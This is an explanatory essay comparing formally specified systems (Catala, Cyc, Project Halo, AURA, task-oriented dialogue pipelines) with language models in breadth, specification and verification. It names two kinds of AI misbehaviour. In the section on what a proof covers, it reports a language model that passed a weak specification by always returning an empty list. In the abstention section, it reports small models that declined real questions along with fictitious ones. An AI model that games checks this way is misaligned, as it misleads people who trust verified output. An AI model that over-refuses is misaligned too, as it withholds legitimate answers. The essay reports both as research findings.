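# Can formally specified systems match the breadth of language models?

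## What breadth, specification and verification mean

A formally specified system is a computer system whose inputs, rules and permitted outputs are written in a language with exact meaning, so that a machine can check its answers. Rule bases and planners are examples, as are proof checkers, which are small programs that accept a proof only if every step follows the rules of a logic. A language model is a neural network that has learnt from a very large body of text how text continues. It accepts requests in ordinary words on almost any subject, but its answers come without proof. Writers disagree about whether formally specified systems could cover as wide a range of subjects as language models, partly because they use words such as "broad", "formal" and "verified" to mean different things.

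People have wanted both for decades. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021), a paper on a programming language for statutes, cites a 1956 article in which Layman Allen proposed symbolic logic as a cure for ambiguous legal drafting. It also cites the 1986 work of Sergot, Kowalski and colleagues, who wrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program. According to the paper, this line of work never caught on in the organisations that run legal software. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well language models write programs together with proofs, reports that formal verification likewise reaches only a tiny fraction of all software, because it takes far more labour than programming does.

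### One conversation, five requests

Suppose an unmarried user sells a home at a $280,000 gain after living in it for three years, and asks a chat assistant whether the gain is taxable under section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code. The user then asks it to find the concentration of a salt solution, fix a sorting function that loses repeated entries, and write a condolence letter to an aunt whose husband has died. Finally, the user asks it to explain the tax result to the aunt in the letter.

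A specification states exactly which outputs are correct for each input. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) divides it into a precondition, which the input must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the input and output must satisfy together. Neither part describes how the program works. A program f meets its specification if, for every input x that satisfies the precondition, x and f(x) together satisfy the postcondition.

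Such a statement exists, at least in part, for the tax request. Section 121 excludes the gain on a principal residence from taxable income if the taxpayer owned the house and lived in it for periods adding up to two years within the five years before the sale. A later paragraph caps the exclusion at $250,000, which leaves $30,000 of this gain taxable. To write these paragraphs in their language, Catala, Merigoux and colleagues had to settle points that the prose leaves open. They fixed a year at 365 days, as the accompanying regulation does, and specified that the periods of ownership and residence need not overlap. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) contains a version of the same section in Logical English, a restricted English that a computer can run. Where the drafters could have meant either of two things, this version adopts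 the reading assumed in Catala. The section also consists largely of default rules, which hold unless an exception is known. Another such sale within the previous two years would cancel the whole exclusion, so the $30,000 figure holds only as long as no such sale turns up.

The chemistry request has a one-line specification. The concentration c is the amount of dissolved substance divided by the volume of the solution, where the amount is the mass divided by the molar mass. If the user dissolves 5.84 grams of sodium chloride (58.44 grams per mole) and adds water to make half a litre of solution, c is 0.2 moles per litre. This result depends on the precondition that the volume is that of the finished solution, not of the water added, and that the salt is dry and pure. The user has to supply these facts, because they cannot be derived from the equation.

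*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) calls sorting "the canonical example for any specification language". The output must be in order, and it must be a permutation of the input. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) states this for every list of natural numbers and defines permutation partly by counting how often each element occurs, so the user's function, which drops duplicates, fails. Both conditions are necessary, because a function that always returns an empty list meets the first and one that returns its input unchanged meets the second.

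Even a specification this short leaves something open. In Djinnlang, the programmer writes only specifications, and a language model writes the program and the proofs. The compiler requires proofs that an acceptable output exists for every valid input and that any two acceptable outputs for the same input are equal. Sorting whole numbers meets the second requirement, but sorting customer records by surname fails it if two customers share a surname, because either order satisfies the specification. The user then has to say which order they want. The specification also doesn't cover speed, which presumably matters to a user who asks for a repair. In experiments by Henniger and colleagues, optimised Sudoku solvers from two language models both had complete proofs, but on the hardest set of puzzles one took 0.13 seconds and the other took 47.8 seconds.

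Nobody has a specification that captures what makes a condolence letter good. A program could check that the letter has at most 200 words, spells the name of the person who died correctly and doesn't mention money, but a cold letter can meet all of these conditions. In *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models*, Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2025) point out that formal verification can guarantee nothing about a requirement that has no formal notation. They are discussing software requirements, which are much easier to specify than the tact a condolence letter needs.

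The last request is harder than either of its parts. It breaks the sensible condition about money, so the earlier list of conditions no longer works. Part of the answer can still be checked, because the figure in the letter must match the one the tax rules give. But a correct figure can still mislead this reader. Under section 121, a surviving spouse who sells within two years of the death can, on certain conditions, exclude up to $500,000. If the aunt is thinking of selling her own house, she may read about a $250,000 limit in the letter and wrongly conclude that it applies to her.

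### Soundness, completeness and abstention

Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a system, or a single output, meets its specification. How far the proof can be trusted depends on the checker. A proof system is sound if it proves only true statements, and complete if it can prove every true statement in its range. Some checkers put random questions to the prover, and their soundness and completeness come with error rates. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) defines a completeness error as the checker rejecting an honest proof of a true claim, and a soundness error as the checker accepting a false claim, even when the prover chooses its strategy to deceive. For one tier of its test tasks, the paper gives a soundness error below 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million.

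These guarantees depend on a verifier that performs its checks exactly. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses a language model as the verifier and therefore claims no formal soundness. The paper measures how well the model's verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones.

A system that answers requests is sound if every answer it guarantees is correct under the specification, and complete if it finds an answer whenever the specification admits one. Usage varies. The paper on patience sort, for example, calls a sorting function sound when it meets the whole specification. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that refuses every request never gives a wrong answer.

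This is why abstention belongs with the other two terms. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, and includes partial forms, such as saying that one cannot answer and then offering a guess. In the survey, a model can have grounds to abstain because the query has no answer, because the model lacks confidence, or because an answer would offend human values. For a conversation like the one above, it is useful to widen the definition slightly, so that a system also abstains if it answers without a guarantee and says so. The letter could then go out with a statement that nobody has proved anything about its tone. Formally specified systems abstain too. A Catala program stops with an error when it needs a fact that nobody has supplied, or when two rules apply and neither has priority.

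The usual way to judge abstention is to weigh errors against refusals, an approach that *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work by Chow in 1970. Coverage is the share of requests that a system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods by their risk at equal coverage. In an illustration from *Post-Abstention* (2023), a model that answers everything with 70% accuracy reaches 85% once it may decline, but its coverage falls to 71%. For every hundred questions, it therefore gives about 10 fewer correct answers and 19 fewer wrong ones. Frequent refusal is not a sign of good judgement. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, the three small models that declined most often also tended to decline more questions about real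 concepts.

### What a proof covers

When someone calls a system "verified", the claim may be about the whole system, a single output, or whether the specification matches what people want. Each claim needs different evidence, and establishing one does little to establish the others.

A proof about a whole system holds for every permitted input. For the sorting function, it would cover all lists, including those no tester would think of. But the proof covers only what is included in the "system". Merigoux and colleagues proved that the most delicate step in translating Catala programs, which turns rules with exceptions into ordinary program code, is correct. The proof took 3,500 lines and one person-month. It leaves out some features of the language, and the working compiler contains a separate version of the step, about a hundred lines long, which the researchers compared with the proved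 version by eye. Because the proof is only about this translation step, it doesn't show whether anyone has read section 121 correctly.

Proving one output correct is often much easier than proving a system correct for every input. For example, a few lines of code can check a sorted list against the user's original by counting the elements and checking the order, whatever produced the result. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a similar design, the Self-Proving Models of Amit and colleagues, in which a fixed verifier queries the trained model about each answer. Soundness, the guarantee that protects the user from accepting a wrong answer, holds against every possible prover, including a badly trained or dishonest model. It does not guarantee that the model will produce a right answer, and the designers can only measure how often the model convinces the verifier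 on some distribution of inputs.

Neither proof shows that the specification describes the world accurately or captures what the user wants. Bursuc and colleagues give an example from their benchmark, a specification meant for a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. It said that an element occurs in the result exactly when it both occurs in the input and has a count of one in the result. A language model submitted a program that always returns the empty list. The proof checker correctly accepted it, because both sides of the condition are then false for every element, which satisfies the condition, and an empty list is sorted. When the researchers inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, they found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original.

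A specification may also be weak on purpose. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports a proof about a program that sorts the even and odd positions of an array separately. The proof has to work through both sorting phases, but the theorem establishes only that the program finishes successfully and that the output has the same length as the input. Calling this a "verified sorting program" would be accurate, but most people would wrongly take it to mean that the program has been proved to sort correctly.

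Automated checks can find some faults in a specification. Henniger and colleagues found four bugs in the draft specification of their own compiler because the bugs made some statements impossible to prove. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* tests specifications against known examples. A specification should be provable for an input with its correct output, but not after that output is corrupted. This test depends on having correct outputs, and a consistent specification that is wrong about the law will still pass if the examples share its mistake.

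A formally specified rule can therefore be wrong. If the tax rules contain $520,000 where the statute has $250,000, every derivation is still valid and open to inspection, but the user is wrongly told that no tax is due. Real rule bases contain such errors. Merigoux and colleagues formalised French family benefits and compared their rules with OpenFisca, the open-source project that holds the code of the official benefits simulator. They found that OpenFisca's explicit, public code lacked an exception for single-child families in overseas territories.

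The little evidence available suggests that human reading, the obvious remedy, is a weak one. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 French law students the Catala version of section 121 with one comparison sign deliberately reversed. After a question session, seven were ready to certify that the code did exactly what the law says, but only two of those seven had spotted the error. The researchers found this encouraging, given that the students had no programming experience and little familiarity with US tax law, but it would be less encouraging if such reading were used to approve tax software for release.

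### Three kinds of breadth

Breadth is the range of unrelated domains in which a system gives usable answers without being rebuilt. A domain is a subject with its own vocabulary, rules and standard for a correct answer. The conversation with the bereaved aunt's relative requires breadth in three ways.

Coverage of many domains is the most familiar kind of breadth. A tax calculator, a chemistry package and a verified sorting library, installed side by side, would cover the first three requests, and each could be excellent. But the collection would lack free movement between domains. The user changes subject without warning, never names the program that should take over, and three topics later says "the tax result", expecting the assistant to know which one. The system has to recognise that the domain has changed and carry the earlier answer along. Combination requires still more, because the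 letter to the aunt must meet the standards of both tax law and condolence in the same sentences. A system with the other two kinds of breadth could still fail here, for instance by pasting a correct computation under a sympathetic paragraph.

General methods are broad in what people could specify with them. Djinnlang can express a Sudoku solver, a compression program and an interpreter for a small programming language, but each needed its own specification, between 70 and 166 lines long, before anything could run. Catala has handled both American tax law and French family benefits, and the benefits alone took about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. A language model, by contrast, already has usable material on all five requests when the conversation starts. Cyc, the long-running attempt to write everyday knowledge down as rules, aimed at the same readiness by formal means.

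The difference is largely in who does the work and when. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions between programmers and tax lawyers to formalise about 15% of section 121 of the Internal Revenue Code. They estimate that a small team could finish the whole code in a few years. Autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal one, might shorten that considerably if the translations are faithful. The formalised tax code would still cover only one domain, and the user in this conversation leaves that domain after the first question.

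## Writing knowledge down as rules in Cyc and Project Halo

To add a new domain to a rule base, someone chooses the concepts, writes rules that connect them, tests the result on questions with known answers, and fixes the errors. For the salt solution in the earlier conversation, the concepts would include substance, solution, mass and volume, and one of the rules would be the equation for concentration. A test question might then be about the concentration of sodium ions. The rule base can't answer it until someone adds a list of strong electrolytes and a rule that they split completely into ions when they dissolve. Vinegar would be a good next test, because acetic acid splits only partly and needs a different rule.

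Engineers building expert systems in the 1980s went through these steps for one narrow subject at a time. They interviewed a specialist, such as an expert in infectious diseases, and wrote down the specialist's judgements as if-then rules. A narrow subject kept the rules few and the reasoning fast, but the programs had no way to detect when a case fell outside their subject. A medical system given a description of a rusty car could diagnose measles from the reddish spots. Expert systems also had no common vocabulary, so building a second one covered another subject without connecting it to the first.

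Two later projects tried to overcome this. Cyc set out to write down the common sense that all subjects share. Project Halo encoded parts of science textbooks and then tested the resulting programs with an exam.

### Cyc's common-sense rules

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes Cyc four decades later. Lenat's coauthor, Gary Marcus, is a cognitive scientist and a critic of language models. The article is detailed, but Lenat led the project, and the article's figures come from his company, Cycorp.

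To decide what to write down, Cycorp's staff read random texts and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. If someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is changed to "roof", they know it refers to the barn. From this, an ontologist (Cycorp's term for the people who write the rules) would record that horses have heads and barns don't, and would then look for the most general version that is still true. "Horses have heads" becomes "animals have heads". "Different horses don't share a leg" becomes "different physical objects don't share physical parts", but extending that rule beyond parts would be a mistake, since different objects often share an owner or a price.

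The project would not have been feasible without such generalisation. Recording separately that no moose is a mouse, no mouse is a trout and so on, for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take on the order of a hundred million rules. Cyc instead uses one rule, which treats any two groups in the biologists' classification as having no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

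Even so, people wrote tens of millions of assertions for the knowledge base by hand, and Lenat and Marcus estimate the effort at 2,000 person-years. Liu's critical essay *Cyc* gives the same figure for labour, along with 30 million rules and a cost of $200 million. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 4 million hours, or about eight minutes and seven dollars per rule. This average includes the work of the programmers who built the reasoning software, so writing the rules took less time. The time per rule also varied widely. Around 1990, the team estimated about 80 minutes for a single rule, including debugging.

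Eight minutes is a short time, but there were too many assertions to write, and hiring more people did not help. When Cycorp tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work lost coherence and the reporting chains grew longer. In 1985 the team expected to encode 30,000 encyclopaedia articles in about 150 person-years, after which Cyc would be ready for use, but the actual effort was thirteen times as large.

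A knowledge base of this size also contains statements that conflict. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so Cyc can't assert both "there are Jedi" and "there are no Jedi" without qualification. It therefore assigns each assertion to a context, which carries assumptions such as a year, a place or somebody's beliefs. In the *Star Wars* context Cyc can name several Jedi, while in the real-world context it answers that there are none. When a new assertion contradicts an old one, a software tool alerts the ontologist, who can often resolve the conflict by assigning the two to different years or different groups of believers. Cyc has about 10,000 named contexts.

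Using contexts takes extra work. A trained ontologist can take several minutes to choose the right one for a new assertion, and someone also has to write rules for reasoning across contexts. If P holds in one context and "P implies Q" holds in another, it isn't obvious where Q holds. The letter to the aunt has this problem, since the user's tax limit may differ from the aunt's.

### From a first step to a smile

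Lenat and Marcus illustrate the reasoning by asking whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. In logic, the situation becomes a list of facts. A person p has a daughter d, d walks in an event e, p sees e, and d did not walk in any earlier event.

Six rules supply the common sense. People love their children, and a daughter is one of a person's children. Anyone who sees an event knows who did what in it. A first step is a significant accomplishment. Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy, and when something makes you happy, you smile. Written in logic, the rule about love is

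(∀x)(∀y) ((Person(x) ∧ parent(x, y)) → loves(x, y)).

In words: for any x and y, if x is a person and x is a parent of y, then x loves y.

To prove that p is smiling during e, the program assumes that p is not smiling and combines statements until it reaches a contradiction. The rules about daughters and love together imply that people love their daughters, and the facts then imply that p loves d. Because p sees e, p knows that d has walked. There was no earlier walk, so this was a first step and therefore a significant accomplishment. So p is happy and smiles, which contradicts the assumption. The assumption must be false, and the chain of steps also explains why p is smiling. Cyc can print such a chain in stilted but readable English, with the origin of every rule.

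Each step is valid, but the conclusion is not certain, because some parents don't love their children and a happy parent with a bad toothache may not smile. Nearly all of Cyc's rules are default rules with exceptions like these, so Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument and put "theorem proving" in quotation marks.

A rough calculation shows how much exceptions weaken the guarantee. If each of the six rules holds in 95% of cases, independently of the others, all six hold together in 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of cases. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If every step used a new rule that holds in 99% of cases, again independently, all the rules would hold together in only about 37% of cases. The conclusion might still be true for some other reason, but the argument would no longer be good grounds for believing it. Real chains should do better than this because they reuse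 rules and include steps that have no exceptions, such as arithmetic.

Section 121 of the tax code also consists of default rules, but the statute lists the exceptions, so a programmer can encode all of them and anyone can check the list. Nobody has a comparable list of the circumstances in which a happy parent doesn't smile.

Rules with exceptions can support opposite conclusions, so Cyc gathers arguments for and against each answer and then applies further rules to choose between them. Suppose the knowledge base contains one rule that most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home and another that most people in the city of Vitoria speak mainly Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc chooses the argument that he speaks mainly Basque, because the rule about Vitoria is more specific.

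At best, Cyc could guarantee that an answer follows from rules somebody wrote down and that it has found no better argument against that answer. This is much weaker than a proof that the answer is correct, but a user can inspect every rule in the argument and reject any of them, which is valuable in medicine or finance.

### Why an expressive logic is slow

Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls that Lenat at first thought the main problem was searching for correct inferences. The search looks easy in the example of the smiling parent because the six necessary rules are given, but Cyc has to find them among tens of millions. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from everything in the knowledge base could yield tens of billions of new conclusions, and a few more steps could yield trillions of trillions.

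How hard the search is depends on what the logic can express. The simplest logic treats whole statements as units that are either true or false. With n statements, there are 2ⁿ combinations to check in the worst case, or about a billion for 30 statements. The search can be slow, but it always finishes.

First-order logic adds variables and the words "every" and "some". A system needs these to distinguish "every Swede has a king", where all Swedes share one king, from "every Swede has a mother", where they don't share one mother. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every first-order statement, whether it follows from given premises. A long enough search will find a proof if one exists, but the search may run forever if none does, and there is no general way to tell in advance whether it will end.

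Higher-order logic also allows statements about properties and about other statements, but in its standard form no proof procedure can find every valid statement. Researchers call this the trade-off between expressiveness and tractability, which Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman analysed in the 1980s.

Most builders of symbolic systems respond by restricting the language. A knowledge graph, for instance, records simple links such as "Austin is in Texas", which a computer can follow very quickly. But it has no natural way to express that one government wants another to worry about what a third will do. Cycorp was unwilling to give up sentences like that, since people write them every day. By the late 1980s it had moved Cyc from a simple frame notation, similar to a knowledge graph, to CycL, a higher-order language.

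Cyc gets its speed by separating what it stores from how it reasons. It stores every assertion in CycL, but may also store it in other forms that suit particular fast programs. Cyc had 20 of these specialised reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 in 2023. One handles relations that chain together, such as location. To determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover would have to follow many links, from city to state to country and so on. The specialised reasoner has already worked out all such chains, so it looks the answer up in one step. Other reasoners solve sets of linear equations, apply the quadratic formula or balance chemical equations. To answer a question, Cyc repeatedly runs the most efficient reasoner that can make progress, until it has an answer or runs out of time.

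Cyc kept a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat writes in a footnote that more than a million queries in a row that used it had timed out, and that when the team looked further back, the same had been true for decades. The team switched it off about ten years before the article, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

The general prover was the only part of Cyc that could, in principle, attempt any question expressible in Cyc's language. Without it, Cyc still stores very general statements, but it draws conclusions only where one of its specialised reasoners applies. Switching the prover off did no harm in practice, which suggests that Cyc had only ever been usable on questions its specialised reasoners could handle.

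Cyc met the same limit in new applications, where it sometimes got the right answers but took far too long. The team then showed Cyc's reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided such a laborious route, and often built a new reasoner from their answers. They built the reasoner for balancing chemical equations this way. An expressive language was therefore not enough to give Cyc breadth. Each extra reasoner also adds to what a user has to trust, because it is a separate program that must agree with the logic it stands in for. Lenat and Marcus mention no formal verification of that agreement.

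### A chemistry exam for three rule bases

There is no complete list of what common sense includes, so it is hard to say how much of it Cyc covers. Project Halo avoided this problem by starting from a textbook. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company, Vulcan Inc., funded the project. The long-term aim was to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer new questions across the sciences and explain its answers.

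The pilot began in 2002 and gave three teams four months to encode the same 70 pages of a chemistry textbook for Advanced Placement (AP), the American programme of college-level courses for school pupils. The pages covered calculations with chemical formulas, reactions in water, and chemical equilibrium, and contained nearly 100 distinct laws. The teams were Cycorp, the company Ontoprise, and a group led by the research institute SRI International that included Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin.

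The teams followed the usual cycle of defining concepts, writing rules, testing them and making repairs. At SRI, four chemists first condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page digest of terms and laws. Engineers turned the digest into about 150 formal laws and 65 terms and ran a growing set of test cases every day, and the chemists then checked the output. Repairs were a large part of the work, as Ontoprise found. Its engineers encoded the text without looking at the sample questions, and their rule base could handle only about 30% of them. They kept revising it until it could handle about 70%.

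The exam had 100 new questions with 168 separately marked parts. Each team had two weeks to translate the questions by hand into its own formal language, so the programs didn't have to read English. A committee then checked the translations. It counted a translation as unfaithful if a student fluent in both languages could have inferred something from the formal version that the English didn't support. Three chemistry professors marked every part for correctness and, separately, for the quality of the explanation.

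In 2004 the organisers announced performance comparable to the human median. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) reported that the same systems had answered between 30% and 50% of the questions correctly. Both claims can be true because the AP exam converts marks into grades from 1 to 5, and a candidate can get more than half of the exam wrong and still match the typical pupil's grade. Most of the markers gave the systems a little over 40% for correctness, which corresponded to a grade of 3. The average human grade was 2.82, although this is a mean and the organisers had referred to a median.

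The comparison with human candidates also overstates the programs' ability. The three rule bases were tested on only 70 pages of the syllabus, and experts spent two weeks translating the questions for them, whereas human candidates are examined on the whole syllabus and read the questions themselves. The organisers had to extrapolate from SRI's results on those pages to get a grade for the full syllabus, so the percentage of correct answers is a better guide to what the programs could do.

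All three failed on some questions. One asked for the acidity of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and then asked whether the result was acceptable. The usual formula multiplies the acid's equilibrium constant, 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, by the concentration, 10⁻⁵ moles per litre, and takes the square root. This gives a pH of about 7.4, which would make the acid solution slightly alkaline. The formula fails because it ignores the hydrogen ions from the water, which far outnumber those from so little phenol. To answer in full, a program would have had to reason about the limits of its own method.

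Another question was about the difference between the small 3 in HNO₃ and a large 3 in front of it. All three rule bases contained the knowledge needed to work this out, but none had a method for comparing the two numbers.

After the exam, the teams traced every lost mark to a cause. Many errors came from modelling mistakes, such as a wrong rule, a missing assumption, or a description at the wrong level of detail. SRI had worked with chemists from the start and came out slightly ahead, and the other teams said they would also involve chemists from the start if they could begin again. The explanations were weak too. Some of Cycorp's ran to more than 16 pages, and the markers complained that the chemistry was hard to find among trivial steps.

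The pilot is also the closest thing to an independent test of Cyc's central idea, that a large store of common sense makes a new domain easier to add. Cycorp's entry used many of Cyc's general concepts, and its knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of the others. Ontoprise built its knowledge base from scratch, with 41 concepts and 345 rules for answering questions. Cycorp nevertheless came third overall, slightly behind Ontoprise. SRI did markedly better than Cycorp on the part of the exam that called for some common sense, where Cycorp's extra knowledge should have helped most.

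Cycorp's program was also the slowest, taking over 12 hours, compared with two for Ontoprise's and five for SRI's. After all three teams had improved their programs, Ontoprise's took 9 minutes and Cycorp's about 27 hours. At the time of the report, Cycorp had not managed to merge its new chemistry knowledge back into the main Cyc system. Part of its low score came from the program sometimes returning several letters for a multiple-choice question, which earned no marks. The project showed no sign of the expected advantage from common sense, though four months on one subject is too little to judge its value in general.

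The organisers put the cost at about $10,000 a page, or $700,000 per team. For Ontoprise's 345 rules, that comes to about $2,000 each, compared with seven dollars for an average assertion in Cyc. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since the budget presumably also paid for testing, explanations and the translation of the exam. Still, the gap suggests that a rule costs far more when it has to work with other rules on questions nobody has seen.

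### AURA and the move to three sciences

The method cost $10,000 a page, which the organisers thought too expensive to extend to the rest of science. In the next phase, they tried to do without the knowledge engineers. SRI and its partners built AURA, a program that lets a biologist, chemist or physicist enter knowledge by drawing diagrams. For example, a biologist draws an arrow labelled "has part" from "eukaryotic cell" to "nucleus", and marks having a nucleus as sufficient to make a cell eukaryotic. AURA turns the drawing into a logical rule, and can then conclude that a cell with a wall, a nucleus and a large central vacuole is eukaryotic. The scientists who entered knowledge had 20 hours of training. The people who asked the questions had four, and typed them in simplified English.

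AURA's reasoning engine may merge two items in a description if they appear to be the same thing, which strict logic forbids. If an author equates two water molecules in a diagram, the engine assumes that their hydrogen ions are the same as well. Gunning and colleagues acknowledge that this method is unsound, but they report that it rarely goes wrong and that it saves authors from having to state exactly how many parts of each kind everything has. Default rules make a conclusion less certain because a premise may have exceptions, whereas AURA's merging can produce a false conclusion even if every premise is true.

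For the evaluation, one experienced author per subject encoded part of a textbook and could test the work on a set of reference questions. Outside teachers then wrote new questions.

| Subject | Pages encoded | Share of the AP syllabus | Correct on reference questions | Correct on all new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 44 | 23% | over 70% | 47% |
| Chemistry | 67 | 11% | 73% | 18% |
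| Physics | 78 | 15% | over 70% | 36% |

The physics figure for new questions comes from the article's chart, while the text gives it as "more than 40 percent". By either figure, scores fell steeply on new questions. The chemistry author had fitted the rules too closely to the reference questions and left gaps in the rest of the syllabus. AURA also had no way to enter procedures, such as the steps for balancing a reaction, which some chemistry questions required.

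Even these scores are probably higher than AURA would get in ordinary use. The people who put the questions to AURA already knew the answers and could recognise a correct one, so Gunning and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound. They also rephrased every question, often over several attempts, dropping irrelevant details and adding common-sense background that AURA lacked.

Newly trained authors did worse at first but improved with time. To compare authors, the evaluators used a smaller set of new questions that suited AURA's abilities. In biology, a newcomer's knowledge base scored 21% on this set after 120 hours of work and 60% after 300. An experienced author reached 60% in 120 hours and 76% in about 600. Three biologists in India, whose trainers had learnt the method at SRI, later encoded the same pages as a team. They scored 75% on the full set of new biology questions, against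 47% for SRI's own expert. Gunning and colleagues give only a qualified "yes" when asking whether the team outperformed the expert, because working conditions differed.

If 600 hours cover 23% of the biology syllabus, the whole syllabus would take about 2,600 hours, or a little over one person-year. This holds only if the remaining topics are no harder, and it leaves out the years that engineers spent on AURA and its library of general concepts. Still, it suggests that typing in the knowledge is practical for a well-organised school subject.

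The limits on what the rules could express were a bigger obstacle. No author scored above 80%, even on questions that were available in advance. An early analysis had found that four kinds of knowledge (concepts, equations, diagrams and tables) would help answer only about half of the AP questions, and the team never implemented diagrams. Gunning and colleagues list other gaps, including complex processes, qualitative reasoning, analogy, uncertainty and common sense about everyday physics. They also warn that AP exams test a particular range of knowledge and avoid very complex reasoning, so success on them may not carry over to real problems.

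AURA shows that one method can work for three sciences, but each science needed its own knowledge base, and the evaluators tested each subject separately. The results therefore don't show how AURA would handle a question that draws on two subjects, or a user who switches between them.

### Whether Cyc failed

Liu calls the essay an obituary and concludes that after 40 years there is still no evidence of Cyc's general intelligence. In Liu's summary, which Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) reproduces, the standard is Lenat's own prediction that Cyc would begin to learn by reading and running its own experiments once it held enough hand-written knowledge. Lenat repeatedly announced that this point was near, but it never came. Liu also says that all known commercial uses of Cyc rely on standard methods, of the kind IBM and Oracle sell, and that nothing suggests Cyc has an advantage over them.

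Lenat and Marcus do not claim that Cyc reached its original goal. They write that its knowledge is often not deep or broad enough, that it handles ordinary language less well than a chatbot, and that it is often too slow. They argue that it could supply what language models lack. For example, Cyc could check a model's statements for conflicts with common sense, or derive consequences that the model had missed. A language model could in turn help translate English into CycL. A claim from the model would be suspect if it had no logical argument behind it, and so would a conclusion from Cyc that resembled nothing people have ever written.

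Both sides accept that four decades of rule-writing didn't produce a system that works on its own across all subjects. They disagree about whether the result is worth building on, and there is little evidence that it is.

Most of the evidence about Cyc comes from people with a stake in it. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors would type a request for patients who fitted a clinical study and get a list with the reasons for each choice. The account came from the head of Lucid, the company marketing Cyc. It described what the system should do and gave no error rate.

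Lenat and Marcus report another project with the same clinic. Statistical analysis had linked many genetic mutations to diseases, but most of the links were noise. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link, such as one from a mutation through a protein to early bone loss. Such a chain often implied something else that researchers could check in the patient records, such as a slightly raised level of vitamin D. This is a good use for a rule base, because the rules are needed only to explain links that the statistics have already suggested. Lenat and Marcus don't report how many of the explanations held up.

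Independent evidence is scarcer, partly because Cycorp kept most of the system private. Liu complains of the company's secrecy and insularity, which also limit what a critic can establish. Missing evidence of success counts less against Cyc than a failed test would, but a company with a general advantage over its competitors would have had good reason to demonstrate it at some point in 40 years. The most informative comparison is still the Halo pilot, which used a common exam and outside markers and found that Cyc's extra knowledge made no measurable difference.

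That result counts against the claim that common-sense rules make each new subject easier to add. It doesn't test Lenat and Marcus's proposal, since no language model took part. Their article reports a single trial, in which GPT-3 mistranslated an English question into CycL, so that the date, rather than a person, touched a blue object. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the mistake is weak evidence about current ones. Testing the proposal would require comparing a language model with access to Cyc to the same model without it, and the article contains no such comparison.

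## Understanding requests and changing subject in one conversation

AURA's evaluators tested biology, chemistry and physics separately, so the subject of each question was known in advance. The user who brings up a house sale, a salt solution and a bereaved aunt in one conversation doesn't label each request by subject. Before any rule can run, a program has to decide from the user's words which rule base applies, what the user wants from it, and which facts to pass to it.

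Makers of voice assistants have worked on this problem for years. *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019), a paper about a research competition, says that Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant each let users reach many services, such as flight search and event listings, through one language interface. It lists the large number of domains and the work of adding new services among the open problems.

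### A tax question in five steps

*ESAinsTOD* (Teng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of such an assistant. At each turn, the assistant identifies the domain and the intent, which is the action the user wants. It then fills the slots, the named fields that the action needs, such as a date or a price. It keeps all the slot values so far in a record called the dialogue state, which it uses to query a database. It then decides whether to answer or ask for more information, and puts the result into words. In the simplest assistants, developers write the rules for every step by hand, and the last step fills in a template.

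Suppose a company builds an assistant like this for tax, chemistry, programming and letters. In the user's first question, the word "taxable" points to the tax domain, and the closest intent in that domain is checking the home-sale exclusion. The message fills the slots for marital status, gain and years of residence. It leaves out how long the user owned the home and whether they sold another one in the previous two years, so the assistant asks. It then runs the rules for section 121, gets $30,000, and inserts the number into a sentence such as "Of your gain of [gain], [taxable part] is taxable."

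Each step relies on the output of the one before, and Teng and colleagues point out that early mistakes accumulate and grow in later steps. The rest of the conversation offers plenty of opportunities for them:

- **Domain.** The final request, to explain the tax result in the letter, belongs to both tax and letters. If the assistant picks tax, it may treat the aunt as the taxpayer and overwrite the user's slots with hers.
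- **Intent.** The user wants to fix a sorting function that "loses repeated entries". Those words also fit an intent for removing duplicates, which is the opposite of what the user wants.
- **Slots.** If the user mentions "5.84 grams of salt in half a litre of water", half a litre fits the slot for volume. But it is the volume of the water, and the formula needs the volume of the finished solution.
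- **Query.** To repair the function, the assistant would need a slot that holds a whole program, and no database contains the repaired version.
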